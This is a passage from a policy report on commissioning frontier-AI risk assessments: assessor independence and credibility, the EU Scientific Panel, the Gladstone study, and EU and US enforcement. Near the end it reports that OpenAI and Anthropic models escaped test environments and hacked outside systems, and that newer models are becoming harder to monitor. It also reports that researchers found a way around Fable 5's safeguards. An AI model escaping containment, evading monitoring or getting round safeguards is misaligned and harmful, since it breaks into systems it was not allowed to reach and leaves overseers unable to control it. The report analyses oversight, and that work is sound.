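| Public debate | General unease and little support for growing GM crops soon | Approved one crop in principle anyway, with strict rules |
| Science review | No scientific case for banning all GM crops; some gaps in knowledge | Judged each crop separately |
| Cost study | Small benefits for farmers now, perhaps larger ones later | Cited the future benefits as a reason not to rule GM out |
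| Farm trials | GM beet and oilseed rape worse for wildlife than conventional varieties; GM maize better | Opposed beet and rape, approved maize in principle |

### Which evidence the decision followed

Beckett's decision followed the farm trials. Only the trials gave a result for each crop that matched her decision. If she had followed the public debate, all three crops would have had to wait. The science review supported deciding crop by crop, but EU law already required that. Beckett had other reasons to treat maize differently, such as its lack of wild relatives in Britain, but she said the crop decisions rested on her independent advisers' report on the trials.

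The trials gave the government findings about particular crops, and it had a legal process in which it could use them. The debate produced a general view of GM technology, which was much harder to turn into a licensing decision.

The timing also kept the public from discussing the most important evidence. The cost study came out on 11 July, a week before the debate ended, and the farm-trial results came out after the debate. The early workshops helped shape the questions, as *Understanding Risk* recommends, but there was no second round to discuss the results. The Open University describes the debate as rushed and too late.

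John Whittingdale, the Conservative spokesman, said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed growing GM crops commercially, and asked what the point had been if the government ignored them. An open debate cannot support such a figure, because people chose whether to take part. A separate survey by the evaluators found widespread concern but probably less outright opposition than the debate had suggested, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). But who took part does not fully explain the unease, since attitudes hardened as people became more engaged with the subject, according to Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*.

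Beckett replied that the advisory commission had never intended the debate as a referendum. That described the debate's purpose fairly, but its board had listed an impact on government as one sign of success. Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues note that the government had also promised to take the public's views into account. They conclude that the debate was innovative but had important flaws.

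The debate may have influenced the rules attached to the decision more than the choice of crops. Beckett proposed a compulsory code to keep GM and other crops apart, and said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for other farmers. Both proposals fitted the public's wish for strong regulation. However, the code came from the advisory commission's advice, so it can't be credited to the debate alone.

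One outside objection, that the maize trial was unfair, can be linked to a specific condition. Critics objected that the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the EU was about to phase out. GM maize might look worse beside conventional maize grown without atrazine. European Sources Online's *MPs' call for further trials ignored* (2004) reports that the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee called for new trials on 5 March. Leaked minutes, however, indicated that ministers had already made up their minds. Beckett cited a new analysis by independent scientists who thought the results still held, but she responded to the concerns about atrazine by requiring the licence holders to monitor changes in weedkiller use and to submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the licence in 2006.

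On 30 March the maize's developer, Bayer CropScience, dropped the project, so the approval had little practical effect.

An AI regulator could not repeat this inquiry for each new model, because the trials alone took years. It could more easily copy the early workshops, which took about three hours each. It could use similar workshops to ask how much harm is acceptable, then apply the answer to several models.

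### The EU Code of Practice

Participation can also shape the rules that later assessments follow. In a recent example, companies and their critics each complained that the other side had too much influence over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. The Code's drafters wrote rules and did not assess a model, so the example offers little evidence of how participation affects an assessor's findings.

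The Future of Life Institute reported in spring 2025 that about 1,000 participants had contributed to the Code through plenary sessions and workshops, and that thirteen independent experts led the drafting. After three drafts, the Code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 because the European Commission had extended the consultation at participants' request. The Commission published the final version in July, shortly before the relevant rules took effect.

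The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that large technology companies had privileged access. Model providers had their own workshops, and nearly half of the organisations invited to them were US companies. About 350 other organisations, including civil society groups, academics and European businesses, had fewer opportunities to take part and learned little about what providers said in those workshops. Google, however, complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. The Commission maintained that everyone had equal opportunities to engage.

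Google and the campaigners could both be right about the facts. Developers were a small minority of the 1,000 participants, but a small workshop may give each developer more influence than a plenary session with hundreds of people. Neither complaint establishes who changed the text, which would require comparing the drafts before and after each workshop and checking whose proposals were adopted.

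Separate workshops with providers are reasonable if the drafters need technical facts, such as how long a test takes or which records a company keeps. They are harder to defend if the discussion turns to how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would bear the risk aren't there. The Commission could have eased this concern by publishing a summary of each workshop and the changes it led to.

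### Evidence in public comments

US agencies often invite anyone to send written comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence people supply in comments about AI. They collected 13,698 comments sent to 10 federal agencies on 40 proposed rules or requests, all of which had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They removed comments shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments.

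The researchers used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared six kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times that rate. Government bodies also cited more research than businesses, but there were too few government bodies for a precise estimate. Trade associations did not differ reliably from businesses on research but cited more legal and government sources. Individuals cited the least. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and there was no reliable difference between groups in how much they relied on them.

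Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information. That reading is reasonable, but fewer citations do not necessarily mean less evidence. Websites were the most common source, and the study did not examine their contents. A technical report that a company posted online might count as a website even if it included useful test results. Companies can also give officials information in meetings, which a study of public comments would miss.

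The study provides little evidence about ordinary citizens, because most of the short comments it removed came from individuals. It also could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule. It cites an analysis of 854 other federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to defend the rule in court later.

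A regulator commissioning an assessment could make comments more useful by asking narrower questions. People tend to answer "What are the risks of this model?" with general opinions. If asked "How often do hospitals detect an intruder within an hour, and what is your source?", they might provide data that the assessor can use, and the replies might include some from people who would never write a two-page comment.

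### Letting companies correct the facts

Only the company that made the model knows some of the facts an assessor needs. A right of reply lets the company see a draft and point out errors before the regulator relies on it. For example, the assessor may have tested an old version or switched off a safeguard that the public version has. If the regulator based an order on such a mistake, the company would have an easy case against it. *Understanding Risk* warns that analysis loses its value when it rests on assumptions that participants could have shown to be unreasonable.

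But a company has no reason to correct mistakes that make its model look safer. Suppose the hospital assessment contains ten small errors, each of which shifts the estimate by 0.3 extra attacks a year. Five make the estimate too high and five make it too low, so they cancel out and the estimate of three is correct. The company finds the five that make it too high, and the assessor corrects them. Each correction is accurate, but the estimate falls to 1.5, which is half the correct figure and below the regulator's limit of two.

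The regulator can reduce this bias by sending the same draft to someone with the opposite interest, such as a hospital security team, or by paying a reviewer to look for errors in both directions. It can also limit the company's comments to facts, such as whether the test network had defenders. If the company also comments on whether the lack of defenders made the test overstate the danger, it will be tempted to present its judgement as a correction.

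The assessor could send the company the methods and results without the conclusions, and give it five working days to reply with evidence. The assessor would then decide which corrections to accept and publish its reasons. If the company disagreed with the conclusions, it could publish its own response alongside the report, which would keep its objections visible without letting it rewrite the findings. *Principles for Risk Characterization*, the summary chapter of *Understanding Risk*, similarly says that analysis needs protection from pressure to bias its results.

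This won't work if the assessor is afraid to disagree with the company, for example because it needs access to the company's next model. The regulator should therefore see both the original draft and the corrected one. Five days is a large part of a three-week assessment, so the company could check the model version and settings before testing starts, which would leave less to correct at the end.

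### What has to stay secret

Some test results would help criminals or terrorists if they became public. A regulator can't publish the prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon, or explain which step of the work the model made easiest. The test questions, such as those the AI Office has ordered, may also have to stay private. Regulators therefore can't open the most sensitive parts of the evidence to public participation.

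A small group of vetted outsiders could review that evidence instead. For the hospital assessment, it might include security staff from several hospitals and a researcher with no ties to the provider. They could catch a bad assumption about weekends as well as anyone, but they could not tell their colleagues or the public exactly what they had seen, so others would have to trust them. Secrecy therefore makes it harder for participation to win acceptance, but has less effect on the information that participation provides.

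The public can still help decide what question an assessment should address and how much harm is acceptable. People don't need to know how to break into a hospital network to discuss whether two extra attacks a year are tolerable, or whether preventing them justifies identity checks. The regulator can hold that discussion months before a model arrives, when there is no release deadline or secret result to protect.

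Companies may also want to keep findings secret because the findings are embarrassing or commercially sensitive. The regulator should make the company give a reason for each passage it wants removed, and decide for itself whether publication would be dangerous. In the hospital case, the regulator could keep the 100 tasks and the successful attack methods private while publishing the score, the estimate of one to eight extra attacks a year, and the fact that the tests included no defenders.

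## What makes the assessor credible

When test results have to stay secret, outsiders can't check the work, so they have to decide whether to trust the assessor. There are four good grounds for doing so:

| Ground for trust | What it means for the hospital assessor | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Its staff can get the most out of the model and know how hospitals defend their networks | Past tests of similar models; who will do the work |
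| Independence from companies | It loses nothing if the provider dislikes the result | Clients, funders, shareholdings, former employers |
| Independence from the government of the day | A minister can't stop or soften an unwelcome finding | Who appoints it, pays it and can dismiss it |
| A record that can be checked | Outsiders can compare its earlier estimates with what happened | Dated reports and forecasts, including the wrong ones |

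In Cash and colleagues' terms, competence and a good record make an assessment more credible, and both kinds of independence make it more legitimate. Few assessors do well on all four criteria.

### Why the grounds conflict

Many of the people who know frontier models best learned about them at the companies that make them. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, two members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know how a company tests its models and where the tests are weak. They may also have friends at the company or own shares in it, or have left after a quarrel, so they could be biased for or against it. People who never worked for a company may still need its permission to test the next model.

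Suppose the true figure in the hospital case is three extra attacks a year and the limit is two. Outsiders make large errors (a standard deviation of 2) but are as likely to guess high as low. Industry veterans make smaller errors (0.7) but lean towards low estimates. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of wrongly putting the figure below the limit is:

| Assessors | One assessor | Average of four |
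|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 31% | 16% |
| Veterans who lean low by 0.5 | 24% | 8% |
| Veterans who lean low by 1.2 | 61% | 72% |

A slightly biased expert is a better assessor than an unbiased amateur. But averaging assessors' judgments removes only the errors that differ between them, so if the experts share a strong bias, hiring more of them makes the wrong answer more likely. A regulator that needs experts should therefore add a few assessors with a different background, even if they are less skilled.

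Competence can also conflict with independence from the government. AISI argued in its account of its early evaluations that state-backed evaluators can draw on unique national-security expertise. An assessor outside government would struggle to judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon was accurate, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. But AISI belongs to a ministry, and an administration has changed CAISI's name, leadership and reporting lines.

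GAO, the federal auditor, is harder for an administration to silence because it works for Congress. In November 2026, after CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research, GAO published its own tests of chatbots. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That finding alone doesn't show how much more the chatbots help than a search engine would.

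### The AI Act's Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models and can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Office gained its enforcement powers.

Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one listed area, such as model evaluation, cyber offence or measuring training compute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of members to be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Each of those countries should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants. Eleven of the 60 members, against a limit of 12, are nationals of other countries, including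 two each from Britain, Canada and the United States. These rules favour a broad panel over the 60 most experienced people, many of whom work in Britain or America.

Under the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), panel members may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule applies from the time they apply until the end of their two-year term, which the Commission can renew. Someone who had left OpenAI a month before applying would therefore have been eligible.

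Applicants had to declare other interests, including:

- jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and seats on boards in the past five years
- research support in the past five years, to them or to their institution
- current investments above €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the field
- patents, past work as an advocate or expert witness, and the interests of close family

Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as keeping them out of certain discussions or votes.

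According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, and the final version narrowed this to independence from model providers. The EU's food safety authority (EFSA) still has a stricter rule in one respect. Its *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on people who work for the food industry or invest in it, whereas a member of the AI panel could own shares in an AI company if Commission staff saw no conflict.

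The narrower rule is defensible, because a ban on every conflict could exclude most people who have tested a frontier model. But while the rule covers a member's own contracts, it does not clearly cover someone whose employer tests models for a provider. The declaration form should reveal such a tie, and the outcome then depends on how strictly the Commission's staff judge it.

The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission appoints its members, chooses who works on each task after consulting the chair, and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which checks for conflicts of interest and must approve the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission pays members only for work on tasks the AI Office has requested, though all members can claim travel expenses. If the Office would rather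 not investigate a large company, members can still do so on their own initiative, but without pay.

Members of the scientific panel do have some protection. The AI Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). Most work in academia, according to the European Commission, so they would still have an income if the Commission declined to renew their term. They nominated their own chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and vice-chair, Nicolas Moës.

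The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and its members' names, CVs and declarations. It can withhold an opinion that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is broad enough to cover an opinion that is merely awkward. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The Commission's page on the panel lists those topics but gives no conclusions.

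### Qualifications for external evaluators

Companies also hire evaluators to help them follow the EU's Code of Practice, and in 2026 the AI Office began work on what qualifications and independence those evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop on the subject, provisionally scheduled for 15 July. The AI Office wanted participants with experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red teaming and uplift studies, or a strong record of work on the governance of evaluations.

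Experienced evaluators know what a good evaluation requires, but they also benefit if the requirements keep out new competitors. If they recommended that every evaluator have already tested five frontier models, for example, the rule would exclude careless newcomers, but also a university team with better methods and no contacts at the companies. The AI Office could instead give each applicant an older model with known weaknesses and see how many the applicant finds. This would test competence directly, and a new team could pass.

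The workshop did not cover the Scientific Panel or the experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission may therefore end up holding its own experts to a different standard from the evaluators companies hire. A lower standard would be odd, since the Commission could use its experts' findings to restrict a model.

### A small pool of assessors

On 2 October 2025 the UK science ministry, DSIT, signed a contract for SaferAI to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the official notice of the award, gives the price as £63,542.92 and records one tender. DSIT did not invite competing bids. It used a procedure for services that only one supplier can provide, and gave the reason as "absence of competition for technical reasons". The notice doesn't explain further, so it is unclear whether officials looked for other suppliers.

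Neither AISI nor SaferAI appears to have published the review, and there is no public sign that AISI responded to it or changed its methods. The review may well have had an effect in private. AISI deserves some credit for paying an outsider to criticise its work, but the public gains little reassurance from a review it can't read. As with the Joint Research Centre's studies, a short list of what AISI accepted and rejected would have helped.

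SaferAI also works on the AI Office's CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lot, alongside SecureBio, which already had a contract from CAISI. Some of the same people and organisations also appear in other advisory work:

| Organisation or person | Roles |
|---|---|
| SaferAI | Reviewed AISI's methods; partner on the AI Office's CBRN lot; reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* and supplied one of the writers of a 2025 update |
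| SecureBio | Contractor to CAISI; partner on the CBRN lot |
| GovAI | Subcontractor on the CBRN lot; reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*; Markus Anderljung, a co-author of its paper on risk thresholds, sits on the Scientific Panel |
| FAR.AI | Leads the CBRN lot; its co-founder Adam Gleave sits on the Scientific Panel |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chairs the *International AI Safety Report*; sits on the Scientific Panel |

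The two reviewers appear in the acknowledgements of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). SaferAI's Malcolm Murray was in the writing group for the update by Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), as was Maksym Andriushchenko, who is now also on the Scientific Panel. According to *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI provides the Report's secretariat. The University of Cambridge lists five current or former members of one of its research centres on the panel, including the chair, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists ten of its members.

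These overlaps do not show that anyone was biased or won a contract unfairly. The same organisations will keep appearing if few can do the work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Working for several governments also improves an assessor's competence by letting it compare more models and methods.

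The overlaps make agreement between assessments less convincing. Suppose CAISI and the AI Office each order an assessment, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. Both are wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong 20% of the time if the assessors use the same flawed test. If a shared weakness misleads both in 10% of cases and their other errors are independent, both are wrong about 11% of the time. A regulator that treated the two assessments as independent would underestimate the risk that both are wrong by almost two-thirds.

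People may also end up reviewing their own work. If the AI Office asked the panel whether the CBRN consortium's threshold was sound, Gleave and Anderljung would have a clear interest in the answer. The panel's central independence rule wouldn't exclude them, because it concerns ties to AI providers, not to the Office's contractors. The secretariat could and should still keep them off the task.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Contractors can list every government and company they have worked for in the past five years, as the panel's members do. A regulator can also send the most important results to reviewers who had no part in writing the tests, perhaps cybersecurity or biosafety specialists from outside AI. Enlarging the pool of contractors takes longer. A regulator could give a small contract to a new team alongside an established one and compare their results, but it would pay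 twice for much of the same work.

### The Gladstone study

The US State Department commissioned one of the first large government studies of frontier AI risk from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, Gladstone had briefed the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation before the bureau invited bids in October 2022. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024.

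The bureau wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, which already included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Gladstone's answer went much further. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, proposed a plan for the whole US government and its allies:

- temporary safeguards and tighter controls on the supply of AI chips
- preparation for AI emergencies, and funding for safety research
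- a new agency that would license advanced AI development, backed by civil and criminal liability
- an international agency to check that countries followed the rules

The full report also recommended a legal limit on the computing power used to train a model, for example just above the level used for GPT-4, which was then among the best models. It advised officials to consider urgently whether to ban the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. A bureau that monitors weapons could not order most of these measures. Congress would have had to create the agency and pass the liability law.

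The team worked for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, security specialists and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Interviews can reveal worries that employees would not express in public, but these employees had to stay anonymous, so nobody could check whether their views were typical. Some of them estimated the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, with answers ranging from 4% to 20%. Egan writes in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that the report described these estimates as informal and probably biased. No such event happened that year, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest left an 80% chance of no event.

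The report carried a disclaimer on its first page that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. An official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the study. Such disclaimers are a reasonable way to let an outside assessor speak freely, but they also let a department avoid saying which findings it accepts.

The authors' independence soon came into question. Mark Beall, a co-author and Gladstone's former chief executive, launched a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, on the day the study came out. Beall told VentureBeat (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*) that Gladstone had "[done] a great service" and that the real work was now beginning. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's new chief executive, replied that the group was entirely separate from Gladstone, that Gladstone had taken no outside funding,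 and that the department had wanted a neutral source of technical analysis. Critics had interests too. William Falcon, who mocked the warnings about open models, ran a company that sells tools for open-source AI.

Beall's later work does not show that the findings were wrong, and people who conclude that a risk is severe often want to do something about it. It matters more that Gladstone had helped persuade the bureau that there was a problem to study, and then recommended more spending on educating officials about AI, which was Gladstone's own business. The bureau could have reduced both concerns by asking someone else to review the recommendations before accepting the report.

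There is no public sign that the study changed a decision. The department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the bureau's list. When CNN asked the White House about the report, a spokesperson praised President Biden's existing executive order and urged Congress to pass legislation. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit on training. Gladstone AI later promoted a guide for Congress and called better security at AI companies a central theme of its "State Department-commissioned" plan. The commission may have improved the company's standing more than it influenced the department's policy, although officials could have used the study privately.

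### Who chooses and who pays

A provider that chooses its own assessor can get a favourable answer without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five competent assessors would estimate 1.5, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 6 extra attacks a year in the hospital case. The provider has read their earlier work and hires the first, whose estimate is below the limit of two. A regulator that wants to look tough could hire the fifth.

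| Arrangement | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator chooses and pays | It picks an assessor who shares its views | AI Office contractors; the Gladstone study |
| The company chooses and pays | It picks a lenient assessor, who then wants to be hired again | External evaluators under the EU Code of Practice |
| The company pays and the regulator chooses | The regulator needs legal power and a long enough list | A possible reform |

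In the third arrangement, the regulator could choose a qualified assessor at random. With the five above, the chance of an estimate over the limit would be four in five, regardless of what result anyone wanted. But a random draw needs several assessors with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and there may be only two or three for biological weapons.

American companies are about to hire more assessors themselves. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The deadline for minimum standards on companies' internal controls is a month later, 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check.

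These audits could still be useful, because a company may give an auditor it has hired more access than it would give a government, and the auditor may find faults that the company is glad to fix. How much a regulator can learn from one depends on what the auditor is asked to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirming a company's own assessment from testing the model by different methods. An auditor who reruns the hospital provider's 100 tasks can confirm that the model solved 60, and a careful one may also ask whether the tasks measure real hacking or only puzzle-solving. An auditor free to design a new test could answer that question by adding defenders.

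The Forum's report describes how developers decide when to involve outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. A regulator reading an audit should therefore ask who wrote the question, which version of the model the auditor saw, and whether the company could end the contract early or block publication. The regulator should treat a favourable audit with more caution if the company could choose its auditor and did not have to disclose the ones it rejected.

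### What an assessor can publish

Publication lets outsiders check an assessor's record, but companies and security services both have reasons to limit it. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK’s AI Security Institute* profiled AISI, the institute had tested 22 models, found that people could get around the safeguards of every one, and published only two detailed evaluations. It did not name the 22 models, so a hospital choosing between two of them could not have learned which was harder to misuse.

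AISI depends on companies for access, so it has good reason to protect them from embarrassment by keeping them anonymous. But companies can stop it from giving customers a justified warning by threatening to refuse access. The AI Office can compel access, so it has less reason to offer anonymity.

Publishing combined results is a compromise between openness and security. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of tests. Such a report shows the public how fast AI abilities are growing without exposing a particular weakness, but nobody can use it to check the judgement about a particular model that a regulator would act on.

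Vetted outsiders can still check secret evidence. Parliament or Congress could, for example, ask an auditor with a security clearance to report whether the published summary reflects that evidence fairly.

An assessor can also publish forecasts that reveal nothing dangerous, such as that a new model will complete a named cyber range by July. If it makes 20 separate forecasts with 80% confidence, about 16 should come true. If that confidence is justified, the chance that 10 or fewer come true is only about 1 in 400. Test results are easier to score than estimates of attacks on hospitals, and an assessor could be good at forecasting one and bad at the other. Even so, a record of forecasts about test results would give a regulator choosing between two bidders firmer evidence than reputation.

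## How findings lead to regulatory action

A finding can lead to no action even when the assessor has an excellent record. In the hospital case, the estimated risk was well above the level at which the regulator had promised to ask for identity checks. Before the regulator can make that request, the law must allow it and a specific official must be responsible for sending it. Someone must also be required to respond to the assessor, or the report can sit unread until the model is out of date. The regulator's leaders must be willing to confront the company, and sometimes its government.

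Few bodies have the power to act, the will to use it, and a published assessment to support the action. AISI has no power to give orders. The European Commission can give orders, but it has used its new powers cautiously. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department had the power and the will to act, but it published no assessment to support its action.

### The EU's route from alert to fine

Regulatory action can start with the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside advisers to the European Commission. Under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission then informs the AI Board of member states and may use its powers to investigate, but the article doesn't require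 it to investigate or to tell the panel why it didn't.

The mildest of those powers is to request information. *Article 91* in the European Commission's text lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and anything else needed to check compliance. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The panel can ask the Commission to send a request, but again the Commission may decline.

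The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting the Board. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text allows this if the provider's documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert. In the second case, the Office can start testing without first writing to the provider for information.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the practical rules. Testers can get the same access as the provider's own employees, including to the model's weights, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which should help keep the test questions secret. The Commission can appoint panel members directly, use a standing list or hire experts through public procurement. When it judges an expert's independence, it must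 consider contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier evaluations for the Commission. Checking earlier evaluations could catch some of the overlaps in the small pool of assessors.

*Article 93* in the European Commission's text covers the measures that can follow. The Commission can request:

- steps to comply with the general duties of model providers, such as documentation
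- measures to reduce a risk, if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
- a restriction on the model's availability, its withdrawal or its recall

Only the second of these measures, a request for stronger safeguards, explicitly depends on an evaluation. If the AI Office concludes from a contractor's risk model that an AI model needs stronger safeguards, it must still evaluate the AI model before it can request them on that ground. The contractor's work can justify starting that evaluation. The article attaches no such condition to a recall, but any measure has to be "necessary and appropriate", and a provider would surely challenge a recall that had no testing behind it.

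In the European Commission's text, a provider that ignores one of these measures risks a fine under Article 101, even though they are termed requests in Article 93. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

If the information request takes four weeks, the evaluation eight, and talks with the provider two, a model used for a year would be on the market for more than a quarter of that time before the Commission requested any measures from the provider. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures and even keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but it needs initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. It is not clear that these powers would cover a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule.

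### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers, and because a Euractiv article of 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, quoted the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirming that the Commission had used the powers that week.

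The Office wrote to leading developers to ask about security, the use of outside evaluators and the monitoring of models already on the market. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, asking how they complied with copyright law. Most of the letters were therefore about copyright, which has little to do with the risks that the Office's contractors study.

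In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

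The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

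On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The position in early December was therefore:

| Step | Known use |
|---|---|
| Alert from the Scientific Panel | None made public |
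| Request for information | Leading developers and over 30 other recipients in August; OpenAI and Anthropic again in the autumn |
| Evaluation by the AI Office | None announced |
| Requested safeguards, restriction or recall | None announced |
| Fine | None |

No commissioned assessment is known to have prompted any of this. The first requests followed the start of the Office's powers, and the later ones followed the companies' own disclosures and press reports. The Office's contractors or the panel may have helped write the questions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

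The Commission may also face a legal dispute over whether its powers cover this kind of incident, because the models escaped during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Bloomberg's sources described a narrower theory, that the breach would be a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. An assessor could support that theory by showing which precautions a competent developer would have taken.

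The Office is also understaffed and under political pressure. In July it had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which works for the Office as a contractor, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, which would make the Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic important well beyond those two companies.

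### The American order of June 2026

The United States acted much faster. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

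The evidence came from another company, Amazon, whose researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to do cybersecurity work it was supposed to refuse. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House. The government did not publish the findings or name a specific threat.

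Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that other models on the market could already do the same things. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported that view in an open letter. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. An unnamed White House official defended the order to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

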